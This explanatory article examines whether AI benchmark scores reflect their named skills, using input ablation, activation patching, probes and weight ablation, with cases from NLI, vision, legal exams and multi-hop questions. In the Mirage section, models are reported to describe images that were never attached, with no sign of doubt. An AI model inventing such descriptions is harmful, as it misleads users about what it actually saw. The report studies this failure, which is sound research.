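# When Benchmark Scores Come from Something Other Than the Named Skill: Evidence from Inside AI Models

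## What a benchmark score claims, and how one looks inside a model

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of tasks and a rule for scoring the answers. Developers run a model on the tasks, report the share it gets right and compare it with other models' scores. Most benchmarks are named after a skill, such as reasoning, reading comprehension or honesty, and people take a high score as proof that the model has that skill.

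For about a decade, researchers have been checking whether benchmark scores reflect the skills they are supposed to measure. The oldest check is to delete part of the question and see whether the score drops. More recently, researchers have looked inside the model by switching off some of its parts or tracing the computation from the question to the answer. In many cases, they have found that the model reaches the right answer by an alternative route, meaning any method that does not use the advertised skill.

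### How a list of questions becomes a claim about a skill

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) divides GSM8K, a widely used set of grade-school maths word problems, into the four parts that any benchmark has. The phenomenon is the abstract thing of interest, here multi-step mathematical reasoning. The task stands in for the phenomenon, and in GSM8K it is to give a short answer to a word problem. The metric turns the answers into a number. GSM8K uses exact match, which counts an answer only if it equals the one on file. The fourth part is a claim about the phenomenon, based on that number. The number measures only how many answers matched, so a claim about reasoning needs an argument connecting the two.

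Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures what its authors say it measures. Psychologists developed the idea in the 1950s for traits, such as personality, that nobody can observe directly. Passing the bar exam, for example, shows that a candidate can answer exam questions about law, but her future clients want to know whether she can handle their cases. In people the two abilities go together reasonably well, since hardly anyone passes without years of legal study, but nobody has established that they do in language models. *Towards a Standard, Enterprise-Relevant Agentic AI Benchmark* (2025) quotes the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor, who complain that such exams give too much weight to exactly what language models are good at, and that lawyers do not spend their days answering bar exam questions.

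Bean and colleagues reviewed papers on 445 benchmarks and found that only 53.4% offered evidence that the benchmark was a valid measure. They started with 46,114 papers from six leading machine-learning and language-processing conferences, filtered them by keyword and with an automated screen, and had 29 expert reviewers select the final set from the rest. Of the selected papers, 78.2% defined the phenomenon the benchmark was meant to measure. The reviewers judged about half of these definitions to be contested (the reported figure is 47.8%, but the appendix lists 225 as contested and 203 as widely agreed). Uncertainty estimates or statistical tests were used to compare results in 16.0% of the papers.

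These figures describe how benchmarks are documented. For nearly half of the benchmarks in the sample, the authors gave readers no reason to trust that the score measures the named skill. This doesn't show that half of all scores mislead, because a benchmark may measure reasoning well even if its authors never define it, and a careful definition doesn't guarantee a good measure. Two reviewers who coded the same paper also agreed only moderately (a kappa of 0.524, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would give), and the sample leaves out benchmarks that companies release without peer review.

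### Four other places a score can come from

Sometimes the input contains a cue to the answer. The people who write test items leave regularities in the wording, and a model that has learned them can choose the right option without doing the task.

The question may also have been in the model's training data. Language models train on huge amounts of text from the web, where many benchmark questions are published. Contamination is the presence of benchmark questions or answers in a model's training data, and it can let a model recall an answer that it could not have worked out. Bean and colleagues think contamination has probably inflated GSM8K scores, because results drop significantly on newly written questions of the same kind.

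A test may also reward a real skill other than the one it is named for. GSM8K requires reading comprehension and arithmetic as well as reasoning, and about a fifth of the benchmarks in the review required an output format that can itself cause a model to make mistakes. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) looked for such mismatches by running 53 models on 56 benchmarks and comparing how each benchmark ranked the models. Two tests of the same skill should produce similar rankings, and more similar ones than two tests of different skills. Tests of capabilities such as knowledge and reasoning often failed to meet this standard. The most awkward case was BBQ, a question-answering test for social bias, whose accuracy score ranked models more like the reasoning benchmarks did than like the other bias benchmarks did. Companies often report BBQ accuracy as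 their only bias result when they release a model. Still, rankings across 53 models do not show how a single model handles a single question, and if some models are better at everything, the correlations between all the benchmarks rise.

The hardest case to spot is a model that reaches the right answers by a different internal procedure from the one the test's designers had in mind. This can happen even when the cues are gone, the questions are new and the test requires only the named skill. For example, on a test meant to measure planning ahead, a chess program might pick moves by how closely a position resembles won games. You can't detect this from the score alone, because the answers are the same either way. Researchers disagree about whether such a model lacks the skill.

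An alternative method of answering is a shortcut if it works on the benchmark but fails when the inputs change in ways that should not matter, such as a new name in a word problem. Methods that rely on cues or stored answers are usually shortcuts. An unusual internal procedure may not be, because it could give right answers on every variation anyone tries.

### Clever Hans and the missing premise

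In the early 1900s, a horse in Germany named Hans seemed able to do arithmetic. His owner, the schoolteacher Wilhelm von Osten, asked questions and Hans tapped out the answers with a hoof. A commission of 13 people, including a vet and a circus manager, looked for tricks and found none. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst then took over the case and published a full account in *Clever Hans* (1911). He brought in other questioners, put blinders on the horse, and had people ask questions whose answers they did not know. Hans got 50 of 56 answers right when he could see the questioner, but only 2 of 35 when he could not. He also failed whenever the questioner did not know the answer. People tense slightly as the taps approach the right number and relax when it comes, and Hans had learned to stop tapping when they relaxed. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) traces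 how the name "Clever Hans" passed from animal psychology to machine learning, where it now refers to models that rely on unintended cues.

Pfungst kept the horse from seeing a human, which arithmetic does not require, and its performance collapsed. One can also take away something the task does require and see whether performance holds up.

The best-known early example in language processing concerns natural language inference. Given two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, a model classifies whether the hypothesis follows from the premise, contradicts it, or does neither (neutral). If the premise is "Two dogs are running through a field", then "There are animals outdoors" follows and "The pets are sitting on a couch" contradicts it. Crowd workers wrote the hypotheses for SNLI, the Stanford dataset that made the task popular.

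Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, trained a simple classifier on the hypotheses alone, using only which words and word pairs occur in them. It labelled 67.0% of the SNLI test items correctly, where always guessing the most common label gives 34.3%. On the two test sets of MultiNLI, a successor with more varied text, it reached 53.9% and 52.3% against a baseline of about 35%. The workers who wrote the hypotheses had habits that differed by label. They used "nobody", "no" or "never" to write contradictions, and added a purpose ("to catch a stick") to make a sentence neutral. When the hypothesis had to follow from the premise, they replaced a specific word with a general one like "animal" or "outdoors", both of which appear in the example the annotation guidelines gave them.

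That shows the dataset contained a cue. To test whether serious models of the time relied on it, Gururangan and colleagues split the test items into easy ones, which the hypothesis-only classifier had got right, and hard ones, which it had got wrong. The best of three models scored 93.4% on the easy SNLI items and 72.7% on the hard ones. The researchers concluded that such models rely heavily on the cues. The gap is consistent with that conclusion, though hard items may be harder for other reasons as well. But a model that used only the classifier's cues would score close to zero on the hard items, because those are the items where the cues led the classifier to the wrong answer. Since the best model scored 72.7% on them, it was probably making substantial use of the premise too.

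Later work suggests that the problem persists. On *Adversarial NLI* (2019), a harder replacement, hypothesis-only models did poorly, but in the second and third rounds a strong model that also saw the premise did hardly better. Having language models write the items does not help either. In *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024), two classifiers trained on SNLI hypotheses scored 0.64 and 0.72 on SNLI, and 0.82 and 0.88 on items written by GPT-4.

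### The parts of a language model

A hypothesis-only test looks only at a model's inputs and outputs. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) supplies most of the vocabulary needed to describe what happens inside the model. The transformer, the standard design for large language models, assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word) given the text so far.

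Given the text "The Colosseum is in", the model first turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. These vectors pass through a stack of layers, and each layer adds something to the vector at each position. The running total at a position is called the residual stream. Because layers add to the stream, what an early layer contributes stays available to later layers unless one of them cancels it.

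Each layer has two kinds of component. Attention heads move information between positions. At the word "in", a head computes a weight for each token up to that point and adds a weighted mix of information from those positions, which is how something about the Colosseum can reach the end of the sentence. The MLP layer (short for multilayer perceptron, also called the feed-forward network) works on one position at a time. It multiplies the vector by a matrix, passes each resulting number through a simple non-linear function, and multiplies by a second matrix to get back to the original size. The numbers in the middle are the activations of its neurons. On one common reading each neuron is a pattern detector with a fixed vector attached, and the stronger the match, the more of that vector goes into the stream. Writing x for the residual stream at one position, and leaving out a rescaling step,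 a layer does this:

x_mid = x + (sum of the attention heads' outputs)

x_next = x_mid + MLP(x_mid)

After the last layer, the model multiplies the final vector by the unembedding matrix to get a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function converts these logits into probabilities. If the model answers correctly, "Rome" has the highest logit. Because the stream is a sum, the logit for "Rome" is also a sum, with a term for each head and each MLP layer, so researchers can calculate how much each component contributed directly. Measuring a component's indirect influence, through the later components that use its output, takes an experiment.

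A model's weights are the numbers in its matrices, and after training they stay the same for every question. Its activations are the values the weights produce on a particular input, so they differ between a question about the Colosseum and one about the Louvre.

### Methods that remove or swap something

Input ablation, which needs no access to the model's internals, means removing information that the task should require, such as the premise or an image, and scoring the model again. If the score stays about the same, the items do not require the missing part. This is little evidence of what the model does when it has the whole question, just as a student who could guess the answer from the options may well have read the passage anyway.

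In component ablation, the researcher switches off chosen weights, neurons or attention heads inside the model and measures what the model can no longer do. Switching off can mean setting activations to zero or replacing them with their average over a dataset. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, consider the average slightly more principled, because zero has no special meaning inside the network. A collapse in the score shows that the model needed the component for those items, but not what the component contributed. In the Colosseum example, the activations at any point may encode that the text is English, that it is about this landmark and that it states a location, and ablation can damage all of this information at once.

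Activation patching is more selective. It copies internal values from one run of a model into another to see which ones change the answer. Heimersheim and Nanda's example has the following steps.

1. Run the model on "The Louvre is in" and save its activations.
2. Run it on "The Colosseum is in", but overwrite one chosen activation with the saved value.
3. Check whether the output has moved from "Rome" towards "Paris".
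4. Repeat for the other components.

The two prompts differ only in the landmark, so a shift points to components that handle the landmark. Copying from an Italian version of the Colosseum sentence would instead locate where the model represents the language. Patching finds only the components that handle the difference between the two prompts. If researchers swap Angela Merkel for Joe Biden in a sentence about who leads which country, patching will miss any component that registers "this is about a political leader", because it does the same thing in both runs. Researchers use many such patches to map a circuit, the set of components and the connections between them that produces a given behaviour.

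Patching can run in two directions, using a clean prompt that produces the behaviour of interest and a corrupted one that does not. Copying corrupted values into the clean run ("noising") shows which components were necessary to keep the behaviour. Copying clean values into the corrupted run ("denoising") shows which are sufficient to restore it. The two methods can identify different components. If component C gives the right output only when A and B both supply correct information, corrupting either one breaks the answer, so noising finds both. Denoising misses both, because restoring one alone leaves the other wrong. If either A or B is enough, denoising finds both, but noising one alone has no effect because the other still supplies correct information.

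Some real models have backup heads that do little until a researcher disables the main head, and then take over part of its work. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a case where the backup compensated for about 70% of the loss. A small effect from ablating a component is therefore weak evidence that the component was idle. Pfungst's work on Hans has a related gap. He showed that the horse needed to see the questioner to answer correctly. His critics point out that he never managed to show that the cues were sufficient, which would have meant deliberately giving them at the wrong number and getting a wrong answer from the horse.

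### Methods that read what is there

The remaining tools interpret a model's activations without changing its computation. A probe is a small classifier trained to read information from a model's internal values. To look for sentiment, a researcher would collect residual-stream vectors from positive and negative sentences, train the probe to tell them apart, and test it on new sentences. Success means that the information is present, but this conclusion needs a control because a powerful enough probe can learn the task by itself. A common control is to measure how well the same probe does on randomised labels.

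Finding information in a model with a probe does not show that the model uses it to solve the task. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) tested this in *Amnesic Probing* on BERT, an earlier language model. They removed properties such as part of speech from the model's representations and measured how much its word predictions worsened. How well a probe could read a property did not correlate with how much the model depended on it.

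The logit lens takes the residual stream partway through the model and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix, skipping the remaining layers. This gives a provisional ranking of next tokens at that layer, so one can see where in the model "Rome" starts to lead. On some models the lens gives implausible guesses. Where it works, it shows that an answer is readable at a certain layer, but not whether later layers use it.

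Sparse autoencoders address the difficulty of interpreting single neurons, most of which respond to several unrelated things. Models may also represent more features than they have dimensions. A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that learns to rebuild each activation vector from a few entries in a large dictionary. Many of these entries, which researchers call features, are easier to interpret than neurons, and people label them by looking at the texts that activate them. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, caution that a good reconstruction gives one workable description of the activations and that there may be others. A good label predicts when a feature will be active but doesn't establish what the feature does. Finding that out requires switching the feature off, or changing its value, and observing the output.

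Joshi and colleagues illustrate the difference with refusal, where a model declines a request. If certain activations predict refusal, it is decodable at that layer, but this doesn't show that the layer computes it. If changing those activations changes how often the model refuses, they affect refusal under the conditions tested. That still doesn't show that they are *the* refusal mechanism, or that the edit would work against a new kind of attack.

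The same standard applies to a claim that a benchmark score came from a cue. Gururangan and colleagues' classifier showed that SNLI contained such a cue. A probe could show that a particular model's activations contain information about the cue. Showing that the model's answers depend on it would require an intervention. For example, one could run the model on a hypothesis containing "not", copy in activations from a run on the same hypothesis without "not", and check whether the answer changes. Both runs would omit the premise so that the meaning cannot decide the label. The result would apply only to the items and intervention tested.

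## Taking away the image, the question or half the query

The hypothesis-only test of 2018 used a small classifier trained for the test. In newer input ablations, researchers usually take an already trained commercial model, give it questions with part of the input removed, and count how many it still gets right.

### Visual questions without the images

In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) tested four models on six benchmarks, first with the images and then without them. They left the prompt unchanged the second time, so it still referred to an image that wasn't there. The models were OpenAI's GPT-5.1, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, and Google's Gemini-2.5-Pro and Gemini-3-Pro. Three of the benchmarks are general. MMMU-Pro has college-level questions about images, across 30 subjects, and Video-MMMU and Video-MME use frames from videos. The other three are medical or biological: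 VQA-RAD (yes/no questions about radiology images), MicroVQA (microscopy) and MedXpertQA-MM (expert-level medical questions).

On average, the models kept 70–80% of their accuracy. The share varied more across benchmarks, from about 60% to 99%, with the medical ones towards the top. Asadi and colleagues call this share the model's mirage score.

The name comes from how the models behaved on a separate set of 200 questions about images that nobody had attached. More than 60% of the time, they described the missing image with no sign of doubt. When asked to estimate the size of a crowd, Gemini-3-Pro answered that there were ninety-eight people. These descriptions look just like the ones models write when they do have an image, so you can't tell from a model's explanation whether it used one.

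To find out how well a model could answer a medical benchmark from the text alone, the researchers also trained a text-only version of Qwen2.5 with 3 billion parameters, which is very small by current standards. They trained it on 100,000 questions from ReXVQA, a large multiple-choice benchmark about chest X-rays, without the X-rays. On held-out test questions, it beat all the frontier models in the comparison and outscored the radiologists by more than 10% on average. Qwen2.5 came out about nine months before ReXVQA, so it is unlikely to have seen the questions earlier.

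ReXVQA questions evidently contain enough cues for a very high score. This is weaker evidence about the models people normally test, because the small model was trained on 100,000 questions from the same source and the radiologists presumably had not practised on them.

### Subtracting chance

The mirage score is a ratio:

mirage score = accuracy without images / accuracy with images

Suppose a model scores 80% with images and 60% without. Its mirage score is 0.75, which sounds as if three quarters of its performance had nothing to do with the images. But if every question has four options, random guessing earns 25%, and both accuracies include that 25%. Taking it out of each gives:

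(0.60 − 0.25) / (0.80 − 0.25) = 0.35 / 0.55 ≈ 0.64

This matters more when a question has fewer options. On yes/no questions, such as those in VQA-RAD, random guessing scores about 50%. A model that scored 80% with images and got no help from the text would still have a mirage score of about 0.63, but its corrected score would be zero.

Asadi and colleagues don't make this correction, but they give the raw counts for three models on three benchmarks. The table shows the corrected results, with chance at 20% for MicroVQA and MedXpertQA-MM (five options) and 25% for MMMU-Pro (four options, according to the paper).

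| Benchmark | Model | Without images | With images | Mirage score | Chance subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MicroVQA | GPT-5.1 | 43.8% | 61.5% | 0.71 | 0.57 |
| MicroVQA | Gemini-2.5-Pro | 44.9% | 63.5% | 0.71 | 0.57 |
| MicroVQA | Gemini-3-Pro | 32.1% | 68.8% | 0.47 | 0.25 |
| MedXpertQA-MM | GPT-5.1 | 43.9% | 65.5% | 0.67 | 0.52 |
| MedXpertQA-MM | Gemini-2.5-Pro | 49.2% | 65.9% | 0.75 | 0.64 |
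| MedXpertQA-MM | Gemini-3-Pro | 37.9% | 77.8% | 0.49 | 0.31 |
| MMMU-Pro | GPT-5.1 | 47.9% | 76.0% | 0.63 | 0.45 |
| MMMU-Pro | Gemini-2.5-Pro | 49.6% | 68.0% | 0.73 | 0.57 |
| MMMU-Pro | Gemini-3-Pro | 44.6% | 81.0% | 0.55 | 0.35 |

GPT-5.1 and Gemini-2.5-Pro still keep roughly half of their above-chance accuracy, which is a lot for a test of vision. Gemini-3-Pro, the best of the three with images on every benchmark, keeps a third or less. Its first two uncorrected scores are below 0.5, which conflicts with one of the main claims in *Mirage*, that every model's score without images was larger than the gain from adding them. The counts come from the cleaning procedure described below, so the settings may have differed from those of the main runs.

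### Telling the model to guess

Benchmark designers already look for questions that don't need the image, often by telling a model that the image is missing and asking it to guess. Asadi and colleagues suspected that this check misses some of those questions. They ran GPT-5.1 on MicroVQA, MedXpertQA-MM and MMMU-Pro, adding a line to the prompt that said the image had been removed and asked the model for its best guess. Accuracy fell on all three benchmarks. On MMMU-Pro, it fell in 23 of the 30 subjects, rose in five and stayed the same in two.

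The question contained the same clues both times, so missing information can't explain the drop. Asadi and colleagues think that a model draws on hidden patterns in the benchmark when it answers as if the image were there, and stops doing so when it treats its answer as a guess. They also found that naming the data set in the prompt raised Gemini-3-Pro's accuracy without images, which suggests that the model had learned something about these data sets in training.

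There are more mundane explanations. The extra line also asked for a written reason, and it conflicted with the rest of the prompt, which told the model to use the image. Or a model told to guess may reason less carefully. With only one model and one wording tested, it is hard to tell which explanation is right. Whatever the explanation, benchmark designers who filter their questions this way will keep some that a model can answer without the image.

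### Removing the questions that models can answer blind

The proposed repair, B-Clean, uses silent removal instead. The researchers first test all the models without images and delete every question that at least one model gets right. They then compare the models on the remaining questions, with images. They skipped an optional further step that trains a text-only model to find remaining patterns. With GPT-5.1 and the two Gemini models, the deletions left 240 of 1,042 questions in MicroVQA, 514 of 2,000 in MedXpertQA-MM and 428 of 1,730 in MMMU-Pro.

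B-Clean removes many questions because of lucky guesses, so its removals don't show that three quarters of the questions can be answered without an image. If three models guess independently among four options, the chance that all three miss is 0.75³, or about 42%. B-Clean would therefore remove 58% of a four-option benchmark even if the text gave no cues, and 49% of a five-option one. Real models tend to make the same guesses, which lowers these figures, but many of the removed questions were probably sound.

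On the cleaned MMMU-Pro, the models got 67–73% of the questions right with images. The cleaning had left only questions that none of them answered correctly without the image, so a model that ignored images would mostly have repeated its wrong answers and scored near zero. These scores are the best evidence in *Mirage* that models do use images.

Scores were lower on MedXpertQA-MM, at 39–52%, and on MicroVQA they were 15–23%, about what random choice among five options would give. The models may be poor at interpreting microscope images, but the procedure also selects questions whose wording points to a wrong answer, and these may be unusually hard in other ways.

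Cleaning also changed the models' ranking on two of the three benchmarks, which Asadi and colleagues take as a sign that text cues had distorted the original order. I don't think the new ranking is strong evidence of that.

 

Both changes swapped second and third place, and the gaps were tiny. On the cleaned MMMU-Pro, Gemini-2.5-Pro led GPT-5.1 by 1.1 percentage points, or about five questions.

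Asadi and colleagues themselves warn that a cleaned benchmark is only good for comparing the models used to clean it. Work on a very different kind of test suggests they are right.

### Answer options without the question

Ukraine publishes the 11,990 four-option multiple-choice questions it uses to test candidates for its appeal courts. In *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next*, Ovcharov (2026) gave Claude Haiku 4.5 the options in eight random orders, without the questions. It picked the right option 38.3% of the time. Ovcharov then dropped the items that Haiku got right in at least five of the eight attempts, which left 8,128. Haiku scored 20.4% on these, below the 25% expected by chance, so a test with Haiku alone would suggest that the remaining items can't be answered from the options. GPT-5.6, which was not used in the filtering, scored 51.5% on the same items, also without the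 questions.

Scores like these need a separate correction because many models favour certain letters. Llama 3.1 8B answered A on 92% of the filtered items, and A is correct on 29% of them, so this habit explains its score of 29.2%, which would otherwise look like a small leak. Ovcharov calculated the score that each model's letter habit alone would produce and subtracted it. The remaining excess was 26.5 percentage points for GPT-5.6, 24.0 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 10.5 for GPT-5.4 and 8.1 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. It was at most 3.1 points for the other 14 models not involved in the filtering.

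The models might have memorised the answers, since the exam had been online since July 2024. To check, Ovcharov hid one of the wrong options and asked models to reproduce it word for word, a task that knowing the law wouldn't help with. Gemini 3.1 Pro came close to the exact wording in 8.6% of cases and GPT-5.4 in 6.4%, so they had probably seen some of the exam. But they were no better at answering those items blind than they were at answering the rest. This counts against memorisation, but the margins of error are too wide to rule it out.

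One item from the exam suggests that the models could also be recognizing the wording of the law. It asks what a child under 14 may do without an adult. The correct option is "minor everyday transactions", and one wrong option is "various everyday transactions". Someone who knows the Ukrainian civil code can tell which phrase comes from it without reading the question. In LEXam, another legal benchmark, options such as "i and iii" refer to statements in the question, and the blind score was at chance.

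This seems to be only partly a shortcut. Recognising the option that states real law takes legal knowledge, which is a large part of what the exam is meant to test, but not the ability to apply the law to the question.

Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025), in *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, argue more generally that a good score from the answer options alone is not always a flaw. All 12 models they tested beat chance without the questions, and GPT-5 reached 55.7% on ARC, a benchmark of grade-school science. They then read 180 of the explanations that three models wrote while answering.

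Some of the methods were shallow. One question was about demonstrating an exothermic reaction, which gives off heat. Without seeing the question, Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the car engine over a refrigerator, a frying pan and a glass bottle because the engine was the only option not found in a kitchen. When the researchers replaced the engine with a gas stove, the model got it wrong.

More often, the models recalled facts about the options, eliminated false statements, or tried to work out what the question had been. When a model guessed the question and then chose the right option, its guess matched the meaning of the original 83% of the time, compared with 9% when it chose the wrong one. Reconstructing a question from its answers is a skill, but not one that a science test is supposed to measure. Balepur and colleagues can't rule out that the models had seen some of the questions in training.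 They also treat the models' explanations as tentative evidence, because a model's written reasoning may not match how it reached the answer.

### Half of a two-step question

Some benchmarks are meant to test whether a model can combine facts, and they can be checked by removing one of the steps. HotpotQA, a reading benchmark from 2018, supplies ten documents with each question. One question is what a football statistics body voted the father of the footballer Kasper Schmeichel to be in 1992. The model is supposed to find out who the father is and then look up his award. But only one of the documents mentions such a vote, so the model can find the answer by matching a few keywords. Jiang and Bansal (2019), in *Avoiding Reasoning Shortcuts*, found a similar shortcut in 26 of 50 sampled questions of this type.

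They then added decoy documents, such as one in which somebody else was voted best defender. The exact-match score of a strong model of the time fell from 42.3% to 26.7%. *REALHOP* (2026) objects to the whole approach because decoys can also make a question harder for a model that does combine the facts. In the Schmeichel example, though, the model switched to the decoy's answer, as it would if it were matching keywords. Instead of adding decoys, *REALHOP* deletes the evidence for each intended step and checks whether models can still answer.

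When a model has to answer from memory, there are no documents to delete, so researchers delete part of the question instead. For example, to answer "Which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born?", a model is supposed to recall that she was born in 1984 and that the United States hosted the Games that year. But the United States is a good guess from the Olympics part alone, because no country has hosted the Summer Games more often, and from Johansson's name alone, because she is American. In the partial-query test, researchers discard any question that a model can answer from such a fragment.

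In 2024, researchers used such filtering to build a set of two-step questions. They also excluded cases where the starting name and the answer might have appeared together in training text. The models had to answer immediately without writing out the steps. On questions where a model knew both facts separately, the best models got about 80% right if the middle fact was a country, but only about 5% if it was a year. So some models could combine facts from memory, but their success depended heavily on the kind of fact.

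Inventing the facts is a stricter control, because then no training text can link the start to the answer. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) reports that models including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o failed to combine two invented facts they had learned in extra training, but could succeed when one of the two was real. The failure may reflect how models store facts from brief extra training more than their general ability to combine facts.

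Newer models seem to be much better at this. The September 2026 blog post *GPT-6 Astra can do a lot of multi-hop reasoning without…* compared two OpenAI models on 24 prompts, many of them newly written, with no visible reasoning allowed. The longest chain leads from Einstein's birthplace to a river, a capital city, its airport, the inventor the airport is named after and finally a chemical element. GPT-6 Astra got it right 20% of the time. Its accuracy rose to 62% when the prompt named the birthplace, 70% when it named the river and 100% when it named the capital. On the same four versions, the older GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0%, 4%, 0% and 30%.

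If Astra works through the chain, its accuracy should rise as there are fewer steps to complete. But the post doesn't include a partial-query test, which would be useful here because few airports are named after inventors, so the end of the question may narrow down the answer considerably. Confirming that a model retrieves the middle facts requires examining its internal values.

### What the model does when nothing is missing

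These tests measure what a model can do with part of a question, but a benchmark score comes from the whole question. On 100 questions, the hypothetical model gets 80 right with images and 60 right without, so at least 20 of its right answers depended on the images. If the other 60 are the ones it can also answer without images, it may have answered them from the text, the image, or both when it had the whole question. The share of its right answers that depended on the image could therefore be anything from a quarter to all of them, and the mirage score would be 0.75 in every case.

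A better experiment is to change the image instead of removing it. Researchers could take the questions that the model gets right both with and without the image, and pair each with a second image that changes the right answer, such as an X-ray of a healthy chest for a question about pneumonia. If the model's answer changes to fit the new image, the model was using the image, even though it could have answered correctly without it. If the answer stays the same, it probably came from the text.

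*Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) describes a related test that uses blank images and wrong images from the same field. Across 15 training runs on ten base models, the models initially answered in 45–88% of cases where they had no valid image. Training them to decline cut this to 3–18%, but they then also declined some questions with valid images. The remaining failures came from the wrong images, not the blank ones. The test measures whether a model declines, not whether it uses the image, so a model that carefully described the wrong scan would presumably fail.

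Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage Probes*, labelled a response "mirage-like" if the model gave the same answer in similar words with and without the image, and "non-mirage-like" if the model said it couldn't answer when the image was missing. They trained probes to distinguish the two using activations recorded with the image present. On matched pairs from VQA-RAD, where chance is 50%, a simple linear probe on the residual stream reached 75% for a small model and 72% for a larger one. Probes that used the difference between the two members of a pair reached 97% and 96%.

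The two kinds of response therefore differ internally, but the "mirage-like" label is imprecise. A model that could have guessed the answer but read it off the image anyway would also give the same answer with and without the image, so it would count as mirage-like. Ben-Levi and colleagues acknowledge that the label is only a proxy. They suspect that it covers both answering from the text alone and building up a false internal picture of an image, and they leave causal tests of this to future work.

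Activation patching could provide such a test. One would run the same question with the pneumonia X-ray and the healthy one, copy the activations at the image positions from one run into the other, and check whether the answer changes to match the X-ray they came from. If it does, the answer depends on what the image contains, even on a question the model can answer without the image. If it doesn't, the result is harder to interpret, because the model may already have moved the relevant information to the text positions before the patched layer. Repeating the patch from the first layer onwards would avoid this problem.

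## Switching off the weights tied to an ability

Component ablation changes the model and leaves the task intact, unlike deleting the image or the question. Researchers set some of the model's weights to zero, then give it the whole question. If they knew which weights handle arithmetic, they could switch those off and see how much a maths score drops.

In *Benchmark Profiling*, Kim, Shim and colleagues (2025) tried this with ten abilities and ten well-known benchmarks. Their results support a weaker claim than the one made in at least one later paper, which cites the study as proof that benchmarks often don't test the advertised skills.

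### From 2,000 questions to a damaged model

The ten abilities come from a standard theory of human intelligence. Seven are kinds of reasoning: analogical, commonsense and causal, deductive, inductive, quantitative, spatial and temporal. The other three are contextual recall (finding details in a passage), long-term knowledge recall (facts that aren't in the prompt) and semantic relationship comprehension (working out how the people or things in a passage are related). For each ability, the researchers had OpenAI's o4-mini write 2,000 four-option questions. A typical quantitative question asks how many apples Alice has if she starts with five, gives away two and buys three. A typical inductive one asks which letter comes after A, C, E, G.

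The next step is to find the weights that matter for each set of questions. A model's loss is a number that measures how wrong its predictions are, and the gradient of the loss for a given weight says how fast the loss changes as that weight changes. The researchers scored every weight like this:

importance = | gradient × weight |

The product estimates how much the loss would change if the weight went to zero. For example, a weight of 0.02 with a gradient of 3 has an importance of 0.06. The estimate assumes that the loss changes linearly with the weight and that only one weight changes at a time. Because importance is an absolute value, a weight that makes the answers worse can rank as high as one that improves them.

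To get the gradients, the researchers fine-tuned a copy of the model on the questions for one ability, then discarded it. They then set the top 1.024% of the original model's MLP weights to zero. Doing this for each ability gave them ten damaged copies of each model. They had tried shares from 0.001% to 4.096%, and describe 1.024% as the smallest that gave a clear signal. They left the attention weights alone because removing those as well wrecked the model. When they did, Llama's accuracy on GSM8K fell from 77% to about 10%, and on one sample problem it repeated the same calculation in a loop.

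Finally, they ran the original and the damaged copies on the benchmarks and calculated an Ability Impact Score (AIS) for each pair of ability and benchmark:

AIS = (original accuracy − accuracy after ablation) / (original accuracy − chance accuracy)

An AIS of 0.06 means the model lost 6% of its above-chance score. If the score went up after the ablation, the AIS is negative. Chance is 20–50% on the multiple-choice benchmarks, and the researchers set it to zero on benchmarks where the model writes its own answer.

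They tested Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Mistral 7B, all small open models, and print the full set of scores only for Llama.

To check the questions, ten postgraduates or early-career researchers each looked at 50 of them and chose which of the ten abilities each question required. They picked the intended ability 92.2% of the time, with rates from 74% to 100% depending on the ability. So people generally see the questions as tests of the intended abilities, but the check didn't measure which weights a model uses to answer them. Some answer keys may also be wrong. In one of the examples that o4-mini was given to imitate, Alice is Bob's mother and Bob is Charlie's teacher, but the answer given for Alice's relation to Charlie is "His grandmother."

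### The profiles

For some benchmarks, one of the ten abilities is close to the skill in their name or usual label. The table shows how that ability ranked among the ten on Llama.

| Benchmark | Ability closest to the label | Its AIS | Rank | Highest AIS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (maths word problems) | Quantitative reasoning | 0.060 | joint 6th | Long-term knowledge, 0.091 |
| LogiQA (logic) | Deductive reasoning | 0.019 | 5th | Temporal and commonsense, 0.033 each |
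| BIG-Bench Logical Deduction | Deductive reasoning | 0.068 | 2nd | Quantitative, 0.069 |
| CommonsenseQA | Commonsense and causal reasoning | 0.026 | joint last | Inductive, 0.064 |
| HellaSwag (commonsense) | Commonsense and causal reasoning | 0.034 | joint 4th | Inductive, 0.041 |
| NQ-Open (trivia) | Long-term knowledge | 0.086 | 4th | Spatial, 0.094 |

In no case did the expected ability come first. On CommonsenseQA, switching off "commonsense" did less damage than almost anything else.

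ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions usually described as a reasoning test, depended most on the weights for analogical (0.040) and inductive (0.034) reasoning, and hardly at all on those for long-term knowledge (0.008). WinoGrande, where the model has to work out whom a pronoun refers to, had the narrowest profile, with inductive reasoning highest at 0.034.

Scores dropped most on the two coding tests. On HumanEval, they ranged from 0.047 for deductive reasoning to 0.328 for semantic relationships. On MBPP, a set of basic Python problems, all ten were between 0.092 and 0.132. Kim and colleagues conclude that coding draws on a broad mix of abilities. But the ten ablations would also produce nearly equal scores if they all did the same general damage and code was easily broken. A single wrong symbol usually makes a program fail, whereas a slightly damaged model can still pick the right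 option in a multiple-choice test.

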